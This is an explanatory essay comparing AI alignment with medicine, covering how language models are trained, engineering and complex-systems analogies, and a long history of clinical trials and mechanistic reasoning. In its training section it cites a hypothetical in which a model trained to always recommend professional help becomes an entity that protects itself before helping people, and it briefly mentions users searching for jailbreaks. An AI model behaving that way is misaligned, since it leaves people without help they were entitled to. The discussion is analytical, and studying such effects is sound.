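# Medicine as a model for AI alignment

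## Why compare aligning a model with treating a patient?

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to avoid harm while doing so. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because developers cannot look up and replace the part of a model that causes a fault, such as flattering users, they train the model further or put a filter around it, then check whether the fault is gone. Any such change to training or deployment is an alignment method.

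Doctors, like alignment researchers, work on a system that nobody designed, understand only partly how it functions, and judge an intervention largely by its results. The usual alternative is to compare alignment to engineering, such as building a bridge. The choice of comparison affects what should count as evidence that a model is safe. An engineer can vouch for an unused bridge by showing the calculations, but a new drug has to be tested in people before anyone can vouch for it.

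### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network a vast quantity of text and has it predict each next word. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are random too. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to make the correct words slightly more probable, and moves it a little that way. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about geography. The model picks up its general knowledge and capabilities from prediction alone, as the software company Posit explains in its *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026).

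A pretrained model continues text, so it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training. One part of this is fine-tuning, which repeats the weight-adjusting procedure on a much smaller set of examples the developer has picked, such as questions paired with good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

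Developers use human judgement to train models for qualities that no simple program can score, such as tact. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a paper on prostate cancer that considers using this technique for medical risk prediction, describes four steps. The model produces several outputs, and a person ranks them from best to worst. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those rankings, then optimises the first model to get higher scores from the reward model.

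Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also writes down what it wants from the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude itself uses it to construct synthetic training data. So a developer can state its intentions in plain prose, but the prose still works only as training material, and nobody chooses each change that training makes to the weights.

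Ordinary software has a feature because a programmer wrote it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. By contrast, he describes generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the network's architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The model's mechanisms emerge from these, and Amodei admits that developers understand them poorly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, likewise describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

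Training a model to change one behaviour can change others, much as a treatment can have side effects. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even where this did the person no good, they write that it might generalise to being the kind of entity that puts protecting itself before helping the person. The example is hypothetical, and the general claim is a developer's summary of its own experience. Post-training, the stage in which developers try to correct faults, is also a growing source of gains in capability, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same assessment.

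### The bridge picture

The designer of a road bridge uses known laws of mechanics and the expected traffic, wind and snow to calculate the load on every beam and cable. The designer then adds a margin to cover poor steel, freak weather and calculation errors. This margin is expressed as a safety factor, the ratio between the load at which a part fails and the greatest load the designer expects it to bear. A beam that fails at 200 tonnes, under an expected maximum of 100, has a safety factor of 2. Laboratories measure the strength of the steel for these calculations by pulling samples until they snap.

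None of this requires perfect foresight. *How to tame a complex system*, an essay from The Roots of Progress, argues that engineers can control an unpredictable system so long as it has known variability. Nobody can predict the next flood, for example, but engineers can learn how high a 100-year flood rises (the level a river has a one per cent chance of reaching in any year) and build the levees higher.

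Engineers have much less to rely on with a language model than with a physical structure. No known law lets them predict the model's behaviour from its weights. There is also no obvious counterpart to a structure's maximum load, because users can type anything. Some deliberately search for jailbreaks, wording that defeats the safeguards, and unlike a storm hitting a levee, they can adapt when the defences are strengthened. Amodei writes that jailbreaks exist in huge numbers and that developers can discover them only empirically.

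Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, accepts that building AI is an engineering challenge. Engineers rely on reliability (parts that seldom fail), modularity (parts that people can design and test separately) and redundancy (spare parts that do the same job). Steinhardt argues that these are not enough for a complex adaptive system, which has many interacting components that adapt to their surroundings and to each other. Examples include ecosystems, markets, pathogens and, he argues, deep neural networks, whose components are their weights and layers. One reason is that the behaviour of the whole system does not reduce easily to behaviour at smaller scales, so a failure may have no faulty part behind it. Another is that the components influence one another in loops, so the system may absorb a correction or respond to it out of proportion. For example, when a city builds highways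 to relieve congestion, the new capacity can attract new drivers and make the jams worse.

The three engineering virtues of reliability, modularity and redundancy all run into difficulty in complex systems. A government that reliably spreads carefully tested messages through many channels may still provoke a counterculture. The branches of the United States government are roughly modular, but they have adapted to each other over time and found ways around their original limits. Redundancy can even cause problems. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, which makes them harder to analyse and may leave a behaviour in place after a researcher disables one source of it.

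Steinhardt's argument seems strongest on modularity, because the parts of a trained network have no written specification to test them against. The example of the American government is weaker, because the fair comparison is with a government that has no separation of powers. Developers have moved towards redundancy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes them adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that no single failure is decisive. These layers sit largely around the network, where engineers can add and remove them, while Steinhardt's complaint is mostly about what happens inside it. Their value also depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, then one attack in a thousand gets through all three when the misses are independent,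 but one in ten does when the same attacks beat every layer.

The Roots of Progress essay disputes the broader conclusion that people cannot control complex systems. Infectious disease is complex and evolves, yet people have cut deaths from it by orders of magnitude. They did so by exploiting a few simple features: pathogens travel by a small number of routes, and heat or harsh chemicals kill almost all of them. This is a convincing reply to fatalism, but it gives less support to the bridge picture, because sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics came from medicine and public health, and people developed them without first deriving the behaviour of the whole system. Steinhardt concedes that the worst traits of complex systems, such as resistance to change and goals that emerge without anyone choosing them, were not yet common in neural networks when he wrote, though he expected them to arrive.

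### A disease that has not appeared yet

Adam Shimi, who writes on the methods of alignment research, asks how anyone could know that an alignment method works. In his account, scientists build a model of the world, draw a prediction from it and test the prediction. Engineers in a field without settled methods tinker. They try the best available idea, see how it fails, fix it and try again. Both approaches need the thing itself to be present. Shimi is writing about AI at or above the human level, and he compares the researcher to someone who must cure a disease that has not yet appeared, with no patients to examine and no one to try a drug on. Researchers may also have only one chance if the first such system is dangerous enough.

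Shimi says that an earlier draft wrongly gave the impression that science and engineering are useless here. Researchers can experiment on present models and toy problems, but each result needs a further argument that it will hold for the later system. Shimi therefore wants alignment researchers to draw on other fields too. His main example is theoretical computer science, where people prove that a whole class of methods must fail. He reads Nick Bostrom's well-known thesis that a system's competence does not determine its goals in a similar way, as ruling out any argument that a sufficiently clever machine would behave well simply because it was clever.

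Shimi's image overstates the difficulty for models already in use. Developers can observe faults in these models, treat them and examine them again, so they can make progress by tinkering. The image still applies to the step from one generation of models to the next.

### Where medicine stands

Medicine can reasonably be placed between engineering and the natural sciences. Doctors, like engineers, intervene to get a result and often cannot wait for a complete theory. Like natural scientists, they work with something they did not make. AI developers make the training procedure, and to that extent are better placed than doctors, but they do not directly design the network it produces.

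Engineering and medicine are not sharply separate professions. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI research, put them in a single class, along with business, architecture and painting. He wrote that all of them deal "not with how things are but with how they might be" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Herbert A. Simon Quotes*). He also thought that people could design a thing without being able to predict its behavior. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he recalls the first time-sharing computers, which served many users at once. People had designed every part of them, but had only fragments of theory for predicting how the whole would behave under real demand. Most designs had serious deficiencies at first, and most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate", so engineers had to study their own product as an empirical phenomenon.

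A comment on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* brings up a second case, aviation. In the winter of 1901 the Wright brothers came to doubt the published aerodynamic data on which they had based their gliders. They built a wind tunnel, tested more than two hundred wings and airfoil sections, and compiled their own figures. Engineering looks a good deal like medicine at that stage, before the laws of a field have settled as they have for bridge building.

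Simon's grouping does not show that alignment resembles medicine in particular, because it also includes painters. Huppatz (2015), in *Revisiting Herbert Simon’s ‘Science of Design’*, observes that the grouping serves the most inclusive possible definition of a designer, covering everyone who devises "courses of action aimed at changing existing situations into preferred ones". The case for the comparison rests on narrower similarities. In both fields, people must act on a system whose workings they did not specify, and must find out from results whether the action helped.

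### Patient or drug

People compare alignment with medicine in two ways. In the first, the model is the patient. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" of AI models that developers would use the way doctors use an MRI when they scan a patient, prescribe a drug, and scan again to see how the treatment is going. *Model Medicine* (2026) develops this idea most fully, including an anatomy and a physiology of models.

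In the second version of the comparison, the model is the drug, and its users and the public are the patients. Proposals to license powerful models before release depend on this version. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) uses a similar comparison. It proposes that regulators of health AI ask for a structured demonstration that a system's values, training and oversight are together consistent with safe and positive outcomes. It models this on biological plausibility, the requirement that a claimed effect make sense given known biology. The scheme also borrows from the supervision of clinicians, so it treats the model partly as a drug and partly as a junior doctor.

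| | Model as patient | Model as drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The model | Users and the public |
| Treatment | An alignment method, such as a round of fine-tuning | The released model |
| Dose | The amount of training, or the strength of the intervention | How much people use the model and rely on it |
| Side effect | An unwanted change elsewhere in the model's behaviour | Harm to people from a model they use for some benefit |
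| Outcome | The model behaves as intended in real use | People are better or worse off |

Dose can be literal in the left-hand column. Anthropic's researchers found the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude and turned it up, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the right-hand column, dose depends on people's habits, which a developer can influence but not set.

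A model can be compared to a patient or to a drug, and an argument that supports one comparison can fail for the other, mainly because they differ in what is poorly understood. The patient comparison rests on how little researchers understand the network. If they came to understand networks completely, much of the reason for treating them as patients would disappear, and alignment would become more like building a bridge. The drug comparison depends instead on how little is known about the public's response. A manufacturer may know a molecule's exact structure and still need to learn what it does to people. A complete account of a chatbot's weights would likewise not reveal how a million lonely users will respond to its company. The fact that models are grown rather than built is therefore a strong reason to compare them to patients, but it is nearly irrelevant to the drug comparison.

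Experiments on a model also differ from experiments on the public. A developer can copy a model, fine-tune one copy, and compare the two the same week, but no one can copy the public. The claim that alignment research can escape medicine's slow pace is therefore reasonable for research on models but much weaker for research on the public.

The results of one study on fertility care can be read differently depending on whether the model is compared to a patient or a drug. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) compares four ways of adapting a medical language model, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement-based training made the model's final answers correct more often, but physicians who rated the outputs blind did not find the reasoning or the feasibility of the proposed treatments any better, and possibly found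 them worse. If the model is the patient, the training is a treatment with a suspected side effect, and the developer may adjust the dose or try another method. If the model is the drug, the outcome that matters is what happens to couples whose doctors use it, which neither automatic scores nor physicians' ratings measure.

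## How did medicine come to know which treatments work?

For most of medicine's history, doctors judged treatments almost entirely by their own opinions of the results. Bloodletting lasted more than two thousand years on that basis. Physicians since ancient Greece had taught that health depends on a balance between the body's fluids, or humours, and that opening a vein removes bad or excess blood. *Once upon a time, inflammation*, a history of ideas about inflammation, lists Hippocrates, Galen and Avicenna among the supporters of bloodletting. Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century dean of the Paris medical school, declared that no other remedy in the world worked so many miracles. He was presumably sincere, since he had bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy, his son twenty times for a fever and himself seven times.

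### Why experience misleads

A doctor sees the patient before and after treatment, but never sees what would have happened without it. Many illnesses clear up on their own, and people tend to call for help when they feel worst, so improvement often follows whatever the doctor does. A nineteenth-century debate in the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* shows how hard doctors found it to apply this to a favourite remedy. One member agreed that when a disease tends to get better by itself, the proportion of patients who recover doesn't show whether the treatment works. But he didn't accept this as an argument against bleeding for pneumonia, because nobody had shown that the vigorous kind he had in mind got better by itself. To find out, he would have needed a group of patients who were not bled.

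Thomas Graham Balfour, a British doctor, used a comparison group to test whether belladonna prevents scarlet fever. The James Lind Library's *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation* recounts his 1854 description of the test. He divided 151 boys into two groups by taking alternate names from a list, and gave belladonna to only one group. Two boys in each group caught the disease. Balfour remarked that if he had given belladonna to all of them, he would probably have credited it with ending the epidemic.

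Even a comparison can mislead if the groups differ in some other way that affects the outcome, which is called confounding. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe cases of a disease and 100 mild ones, and a treatment that helps only the severe cases:

| | Deaths if nobody is treated | Deaths if everybody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severe cases | 40 | 30 |
| 100 mild cases | 10 | 10 |

The doctors sensibly treat all the severe cases and leave the mild ones untreated. The hospital's records show that 30% of treated patients died, against 10% of untreated patients. The treatment saved ten lives, yet it appears to triple the risk of death. Collecting more records would not help, since a hospital with a hundred times as many patients would get the same two percentages. A developer that used its strictest safety training only on its worst-behaved models could misjudge the training in the same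 way.

### Lind, Louis and Semmelweis

James Lind, a naval surgeon, compared treatments for scurvy in 1747. The military doctor Johann Kramer had already advised in 1735 that ships with scurvy aboard should hurry to Portugal and treat the sick with orange juice, according to *Scurvy*, a German history of the disease. Lind's contribution was to test several remedies side by side. He took twelve sailors with similar symptoms, kept them in the same part of the ship on the same basic diet, and gave each pair a different remedy. Five pairs received cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water or a spiced paste. The sixth pair received oranges and lemons, and within six days one man was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest.

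Lind tested each remedy on only two men and did not explain how he chose who got which. He published the result in 1753, but the Royal Navy did not begin issuing lemon juice generally until 1795, 48 years after the experiment. Lind was partly responsible for the delay, because he recommended a boiled-down juice that had lost most of its vitamin C. Other remedies also had distinguished supporters. James Cook lost none of his 112 men to scurvy on his second great voyage, in the 1770s, and credited sauerkraut. Some years later, in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*, Gillespie still wished that the navy would supply lime or lemon juice, which he thought much better than sauerkraut or malt. He pointed out that a Dutch ship captured in 1782 had carried more than 1,200 gallons of the juice.

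Some eighty years after Lind's experiment, the Paris physician Pierre Louis counted deaths among patients to test bloodletting. A review of his *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* gives his figures for pneumonia. Of 41 patients first bled within four days of falling ill, 18 died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 first bled later (25%). Louis called the result frightful. He checked whether age, severity, other remedies or mistakes about when the illness began could explain it, decided they could not, and concluded that bleeding had very little effect on the course of pneumonia.

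Doctors had bled all 77 of these patients, so Louis could compare early with late bleeding but could not compare bleeding with no bleeding. Despite his checks, the doctors may have bled the sickest patients first, as in the hospital example. His numbers did not settle the argument. A reviewer in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals* took his results to mean that the more vigorously doctors bled, the better their patients did. Bloodletting for pneumonia declined over the following decades, but some textbooks still recommended it in the early twentieth century.

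Ignaz Semmelweis had a better comparison, largely by accident. The Vienna maternity hospital where he worked had two clinics, which took new patients on alternate days for most of the week, so a woman's clinic depended mainly on the day she arrived and little on her health. Between 1841 and 1846, about 10% of mothers died in the clinic that trained medical students, and under 4% in the one that trained midwives. In 1847 a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that students were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers, and made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. Mortality in their clinic fell from 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. Most of his colleagues were unconvinced. He did not publish a full account until 1861, and hospitals generally adopted antiseptic practice only in the 1870s and 1880s.

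### Streptomycin

Doctors could also create comparable groups by alternating which patients got the treatment. In a trial published in 1898, the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger gave a diphtheria serum to patients who arrived on one day and not to those who arrived on the next. Eight of 239 patients died with the serum, and 30 of 245 died without it.

The weakness of alternation is that everyone can tell which treatment comes next. According to Matthews's (2026) history of randomization, when Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) used alternation to test a pneumonia serum in the early 1930s, some of the doctors deliberately put older patients in the untreated group to avoid wasting serum on them. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reviewed the results in 1933, and his report was so damning that the council would not show it even to the doctors involved.

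Doctors had particular reason to distrust loose comparisons of tuberculosis treatments, because some patients recover on their own. A gold compound called sanocrysin was a popular treatment for about a decade from 1925. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes a 1931 trial in Detroit in which patients given sanocrysin did worse than patients injected with distilled water. The researchers had split 24 patients into two matched groups and flipped a coin to decide which group would receive the drug.

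When American researchers isolated the antibiotic streptomycin in 1943, tuberculosis was killing about 25,000 people a year in Britain. The British government could initially buy only 50 kilograms of the drug, and the Medical Research Council used most of it for a randomized trial in patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups differ only in treatment and by chance.

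Crofton, one of the trial's doctors, describes the procedure in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). The patients were 15 to 30 years old and had a rapidly advancing form of the disease in both lungs. All received bed rest, the standard treatment, and about half also received streptomycin. Hill used random numbers to prepare a series of sealed envelopes for each sex at each hospital. Each envelope held a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control, and the organisers opened the next one only after they had accepted a patient. Three specialists graded the monthly chest X-rays without knowing which patients had received the drug.

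After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died (7%), against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). Crofton gives 15 deaths in the bed-rest group, but Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, gives a ratio of 3.70 between the death rates, which fits 14. Armitage calculated that a useless drug would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred trials. The drug's relative advantage shrank as the bacteria became resistant to it, and by the end of a year 12 patients on streptomycin and 24 on bed rest alone had died. Later trials showed that giving a second drug with streptomycin reduced the resistance. In 1960 Scottish doctors tested bed rest, which both groups had received, and found no evidence that it helped.

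Historians disagree about why the MRC used random numbers. Yoshioka gives much of the credit to rationing. Patients and doctors were pressing the government for streptomycin, and sealed envelopes spared the clinicians from choosing who would get it. The James Lind Library argues that the trial's real advance was hiding the sequence from the people enrolling patients. Matthews agrees that this was Hill's aim, but thinks Hill undervalued the statistical case for randomization that Ronald Fisher had developed in agricultural research in the 1920s. Hill defended alternation in his textbook until the 1955 edition, more than twenty years after he had seen it fail.

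### What each safeguard repairs

Random allocation deals with confounding. If the doctors in the hospital example flipped a coin for each of the 200 patients, each group would contain about 50 severe and 50 mild cases. About 20 treated patients would die (15 severe and 5 mild), against 25 untreated ones (20 severe and 5 mild), so the treatment would correctly appear helpful. This works even if nobody knows which cases are severe, because the coin also tends to balance characteristics that nobody has thought to measure. The split is rarely exact. With 100 severe cases, a coin will usually put between 45 and 55 of them in the treated group. With 10,000, the range is usually between 4,950 and 5,050, so luck matters much less in a large trial.

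A random sequence gives little protection against bias if doctors can see which treatment comes next. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* explains that a doctor who knows the next treatment may change what they tell the patient, or how readily they invite someone to join the trial. A doctor who believes in a drug might wait to enrol a favourite patient until the next assignment is the drug. Concealed allocation prevents this by keeping each assignment secret until the patient has joined.

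Once patients have been allocated to treatments, blinding keeps patients, doctors or assessors from knowing who received what. Patients who know they have taken a drug may expect to feel better and report that they do, and doctors who know may look after them more attentively. Matthews describes an early example from Nuremberg in 1835, when sceptics of homeopathy shuffled numbered vials of a homeopathic solution and a neutral one, and neither the participants nor the organisers knew which was which. Blinding assessors matters most when the outcome requires judgement, as in reading an X-ray, and less when the outcome is death.

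The groups can still become less comparable if patients stop taking the treatment and researchers leave them out. In a trial of a useless drug with 100 patients in each group, 20 in each might die, including ten in the drug group who were too ill to swallow the tablets. If the researchers leave out those ten, they count 10 deaths among 90 patients (11%), against 20% in the other group, and the drug seems to work. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by counting all patients in the group to which chance assigned them, whatever they took. The bias can be large in practice. In 1980 the Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial, reported that about 15% of the men who took most of their placebo capsules died within five years, against 28% of those who did not. The capsules were inert, so the men who took them faithfully must have differed in other ways. However, intention-to-treat analysis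 makes an effective drug look weaker when many patients do not take it.

### From single trials to ranked evidence

Medicine took decades to make trials routine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, the US Congress began to require manufacturers to prove in trials that their drugs worked. In 1972, 24 years after the streptomycin report, the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane published *Effectiveness and Efficiency*, which argued that the National Health Service was spending heavily on treatments nobody had properly tested. Crofton recalls that Cochrane awarded tuberculosis specialists a "gold medal" for basing their practice on reliable research.

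Cochrane later complained that doctors had no organised, regularly updated summaries of trials. The history of one treatment for premature birth shows the harm this did. In 1972 a trial in New Zealand indicated that giving steroids to women in premature labour helped their babies' lungs and saved lives. More trials followed, but several were too small to be convincing on their own. A systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question and combines their results where possible, appeared only in 1989, and in the meantime many obstetricians did not use the treatment. Researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration in 1993 to produce such reviews.

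The movement for evidence-based medicine announced itself in 1992, in an article by a group under Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada. They wanted doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from how the body works, and to learn to find and judge clinical research themselves. Their approach made use of an evidence hierarchy, a ranking of study designs by how far their results can be trusted. Versions differ, but most look roughly like this, with the most trusted at the top:

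| Evidence | What researchers do | What can still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of randomized trials | Gather and combine all the trials | Poor or unpublished trials |
| Randomized trial | Let chance assign the treatment | Luck, patients who drop out, unusual participants |
| Cohort study | Follow people who chose, or whose doctors chose, different treatments | Confounding |
| Case-control study | Compare the past treatment of people with and without an outcome | Confounding, faulty memory |
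| Case series and expert opinion | Report what happened to treated patients | No comparison group |

The GRADE system, which an international working group began to develop in 2000, considers more than study design, so a careless randomized trial doesn't automatically rank above an excellent cohort study, as it would in a simple ranking. Reviewers take all the evidence on one outcome and rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, conflicting results, imprecise results, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness, meaning that the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect. The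 strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement that also depends on harms, costs and what patients want.

Of the items on this list, indirectness probably matters most for alignment, because developers often have to judge a new model partly from experiments on older ones.

### The critics

The best-known joke about evidence-based medicine is a 2003 *BMJ* paper by Gordon Smith and Jill Pell. They searched for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the movement's keenest supporters volunteer for one. Their serious point was that some treatments obviously work, and that withholding them for the sake of a trial would be foolish or cruel.

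Supporters of trials can accept that some effects are dramatic enough to recognize without a randomized trial. Crofton notes that the MRC used no control group when it tested streptomycin for tuberculous meningitis, because nearly everyone who caught the disease died and any recovery was convincing. GRADE makes a similar allowance for very large effects. But few treatments are that dramatic. In 2018, Hayes and colleagues looked at medical practices that other authors had likened to parachutes. Researchers had run randomized trials of most of them, and only a minority showed a clear benefit.

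In the same year Robert Yeh and colleagues ran a parachute trial. They randomly assigned 23 people to jump from a parked aircraft wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack, and the parachutes made no difference. The trial was sound for those jumpers, but its result doesn't apply to people jumping from 3,000 metres.

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright are mainly concerned with whether results transfer in this way. As *Randomised trials in context* explains, Cartwright argues that a successful trial gives good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it, but that further evidence is needed to claim it will help people elsewhere. *When randomization is not enough* applies her view to beta-blockers, heart drugs that have had conflicting results in recent trials. The drug may have the same basic effect on the heart everywhere, but whether patients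 benefit can depend on their other care. Deaton and Cartwright also warn that an average can hide large differences between patients, according to *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*.

This criticism is largely correct. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, says that clinicians' most frequent complaint about trials is that the results transfer poorly to patients outside them, and that this is one reason clinicians underuse treatments that work. Trial patients are the people who came to certain clinics, met the entry criteria and agreed to take part, so they are seldom a random sample of any wider population.

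The usual reply, which *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* reports, is that a result has to be right for the people in the study before it can be right for anyone else. Researchers can then run pragmatic trials, which test a treatment under ordinary conditions of care. They can also reweight a trial's results to match another population, for example by giving more weight to older participants if the target population is older. *Transporting* discusses such methods, which work only under certain assumptions, notably that researchers have measured the differences between the populations that affect how well the treatment works. Observational studies do not avoid the problem of transfer, because their results also have to be applied to people outside the study.

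The philosopher John Worrall attacks randomization more directly. He argues that patients differ in so many ways that, in any single trial, chance will probably leave the groups unbalanced in at least one way that matters. He accepts that randomization stops doctors from choosing who gets which treatment, but thinks other methods could do this too. He also stresses the ethical objection to randomizing. His main example is a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborn babies with failing lungs. Doctors had already reported far better survival with the machine than without it, and in the trials that followed, some babies given the conventional treatment died.

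The statistical reply is that a trial does not need perfect balance, because the calculation of uncertainty allows for chance differences between the groups, including differences in things nobody measured. These differences also tend to shrink as the trial grows. This answers Worrall's claim about balance, though it is less reassuring for a small trial. His ethical point is harder to dismiss, because the treatment in his example turned out to work. In a later British trial that confirmed the benefit, 30 of 93 babies died with the machine, compared with 54 of 92 without it.

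### RECOVERY

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly a country could run a trial once it had the necessary institutions. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several possible treatments on hospital patients at once, and enrolled its first patients nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 176 hospitals randomised 11,303 patients between 19 March and 8 June 2020. By comparison, the streptomycin trial had 107 patients and ran for 15 months.

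In early June the organisers announced that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were already using widely against COVID-19, did not work. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* notes that eleven days later they announced a success with dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. They had compared 2,104 patients on the drug with 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29% died within 28 days with the drug and 41% without it. Among those receiving oxygen but not on a ventilator, the figures were 23% and 26%. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse. In that group 18% died with the drug and 14% without it, though the difference could be chance. Deaton and Cartwright say an average can hide this kind of variation, but the trial was large enough to reveal it.

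The result came 98 days after the organisers submitted the protocol, and the National Health Service adopted the drug the same day. *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* attributes much of the speed to a data system that combined patient records from across the health service. The trial's design also helped, because the organisers could compare each new drug with the same usual-care group and drop a failed drug without stopping the trial. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* records that they later used the same set-up to test several more treatments, including aspirin and antibodies.

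RECOVERY also had advantages that no institution could have created. Thousands of patients were arriving, and the main outcome was death within 28 days. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia would still take years, however quickly it enrolled patients.

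## Is it enough to understand the mechanism?

Predicting from biology whether a dementia drug will help would be much quicker than running a trial. This kind of prediction relies on mechanistic reasoning, the medical equivalent of a bridge engineer's calculations. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* defines it as using evidence about the underlying mechanisms to claim that an intervention will have a particular effect. A convincing story about how a drug might work does not meet this definition.

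### Insulin

In 1889 Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed a dog's pancreas, and the dog became diabetic. Physiologists came to believe that the pancreas releases a substance into the blood that controls its sugar level. If so, an extract of the organ should treat diabetes. In Toronto in 1921, Frederick Banting and Charles Best made extracts that lowered the blood sugar of diabetic dogs. In January 1922 doctors injected one of these extracts into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old close to death, but it helped him little. Twelve days later they tried a purer extract, and his blood sugar fell by more than three-quarters within a day.

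Few predictions in medicine are as easy as the prediction that insulin would treat diabetes. One substance was missing, the treatment replaced it, and doctors could measure the result within hours. Severe diabetes in children was almost always fatal, so the success was clear without a control group. Even so, part of the reasoning was wrong. Banting feared that the pancreas's digestive juices would destroy the substance, so he tied off the dogs' pancreatic ducts and waited weeks for the cells that make the juices to wither. This was unnecessary, and the team was soon extracting insulin from ordinary cattle pancreas. The researchers knew from the mechanism where to look, but they still had to test extracts on dogs and patients to find out which worked.

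### How a true mechanism can mislead

A drug can do exactly what researchers expect and still fail to help, because it also acts through other pathways. Researchers once predicted that oestrogen would reduce deaths from heart disease by lowering the fats in the blood. Oestrogen does improve cholesterol levels, but it also makes blood more likely to clot, and clots cause heart attacks. Doctors made a similar mistake with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a trial later found that the drugs were deadly. The philosopher Miriam Solomon uses the false prediction about oestrogen to argue that basic science is weak evidence that a treatment works.

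The body may also compensate for a treatment. Diuretics lower blood pressure by making the kidneys excrete salt and water. The kidneys respond by releasing renin, which triggers hormones that narrow the blood vessels and make the body retain salt, cancelling part of the benefit.

A prediction can also fail because of the dose. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar so far that the patient may fall unconscious and die. Other drugs work only at doses that nobody could take. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the antiparasitic drug ivermectin stopped the virus from multiplying in laboratory cells, but at concentrations far higher than ordinary doses produce in the blood. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes the poor record of such attempts to weak mechanistic evidence and excessive hypothesis testing. If researchers test enough old drugs against a new disease, a few will appear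 to work by chance.

Predictions about changes to a language model can fail in similar ways, because fine-tuning can have side effects and a network can contain spare copies of a function.

### When mechanism counts as evidence

Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), set two conditions for trusting a prediction of this kind. First, researchers need evidence for every link between giving the treatment and an outcome that matters to patients. Second, their reasoning must allow for mechanisms that work against one another and links that hold only some of the time. The oestrogen prediction met neither condition. Long chains are particularly risky. If a prediction depends on five independent links, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59% (0.9⁵).

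Howick otherwise accepts the low rank that evidence-based medicine gives to mechanistic reasoning. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson would give it a larger role. *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position*, a paper on homeopathy, quotes their thesis: "To establish causal claims, scientists need the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies." A dependency is a statistical link, such as a lower death rate among treated patients. Each kind of evidence guards against the other's main weakness, since confounding can produce a statistical link when the treatment does nothing, and a hidden pathway can cancel the effect of a real mechanism. Semmelweis, for example, had striking figures on handwashing but no accepted mechanism by which something on a student's hands could kill a mother.

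Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, describe EBM+, a programme that systematically reviews mechanistic studies alongside statistical ones. Mechanistic studies may help show where a result will transfer. Dexamethasone dampens the immune response, which would explain why it helped COVID-19 patients on ventilators, whose immune systems were damaging their lungs, but not those who needed no oxygen.

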